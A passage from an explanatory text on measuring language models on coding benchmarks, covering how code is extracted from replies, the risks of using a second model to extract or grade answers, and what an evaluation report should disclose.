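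To estimate these hidden losses, an evaluator has to read some of the replies that failed. If the evaluator reads 60 of the 240 at random and finds six correct solutions that the extractor missed, the best estimate for all 240 is 24, or 2.4 points of the score. The 95% range is roughly 10 to 50 replies.

### Extraction by a second language model

A second language model can find code in layouts that no one anticipated, which is why *TREAT* and NovaSky used one. It costs more to run than a regular expression, and the result depends on the choice of model and prompt. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured this effect for models that grade answers. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, Qwen3 14B agreed with their labels on 99.1% of replies, while Qwen3 0.6B agreed on only 50.2%. JudgeLM 33B, a model trained specifically as a judge, agreed on 65.4%, and the regular expression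 on 89.0%.

Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't make them more accurate. The researchers trained a small model (210 million parameters) that reached 99.4% and took about 200 milliseconds per reply on a laptop processor. But it compares each answer with a reference, and they didn't test it on code, where two correct programs can look very different.

If a coding benchmark has tests, the second model doesn't have to judge the answer, only find the program. As with *TREAT* and NovaSky, the main danger is that it also changes the program. For example, a model asked to copy the function from the earlier `sum_even` reply might leave out the extra closing bracket, which would turn a capability error into a pass. It might also "correct" an unusual line that was right, or shorten a long program.

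One way to prevent this is to ask the second model only for the numbers of the solution's first and last lines, and have the harness copy those lines from the original reply. Another is to reject any extracted program that doesn't appear word for word in the reply, with some allowance for code split across several blocks.

Neither method ensures that the second model picks the answer the first model intended. If a reply contains a correct draft followed by a faulty revision, a second model that is good at programming may recognise that the draft is better and select it, even though the first model presented the revision as its answer. This is less lenient than accepting any block that passes the hidden tests, since the second model doesn't see them, but it can still inflate the score. The evaluator should therefore compare a sample of the second model's choices with those of a person looking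 only for the intended answer.

Using the second model only when a simpler extractor returns nothing keeps the cost down, but it leaves every wrongly extracted program uncorrected. The experiment with the small judging model suggests that such programs can account for most extraction failures.

### What a report should state

Incomplete reporting can make a result impossible to explain. In a small trial by Arimbur, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt, although 18 of them were easy. It then solved eight after seeing error messages. Arimbur attributes the first-attempt failures to the difficulty of the problems and to the requirement that programs read input and print output in a set way, but doesn't say how many each caused. Arimbur also attributes 18 unsolved HumanEval problems to API errors or extraction faults, again without saying how many each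 caused.

A report on a coding benchmark should state:

- the full extraction rule, including the order of fallbacks, the choice between several code blocks, and the version of the harness;
- how many replies each extraction method handled, and how many of those passed;
- the values of *N*, *P* and *U* for each model and benchmark, and whether the main score counts unextractable replies as failures;
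- the number of API errors, counted separately from extraction failures;
- the token limit, the number of replies that reached it, and, for reasoning models, how many traces started and finished;
- the number of format violations, as in Aider's format column, and whether they affect the score;
- the results of a hand check for each model, with the number of replies read, the method of choosing them, and the definition of a correct extraction;
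- scores before and after any repair, the evidence that the repair was necessary, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing its effect on the scores;
- the name, version and prompt of any second model used for extraction, and how often its output differed from the text of the reply;
- where readers can find the raw replies, saved before any software removed the reasoning traces.
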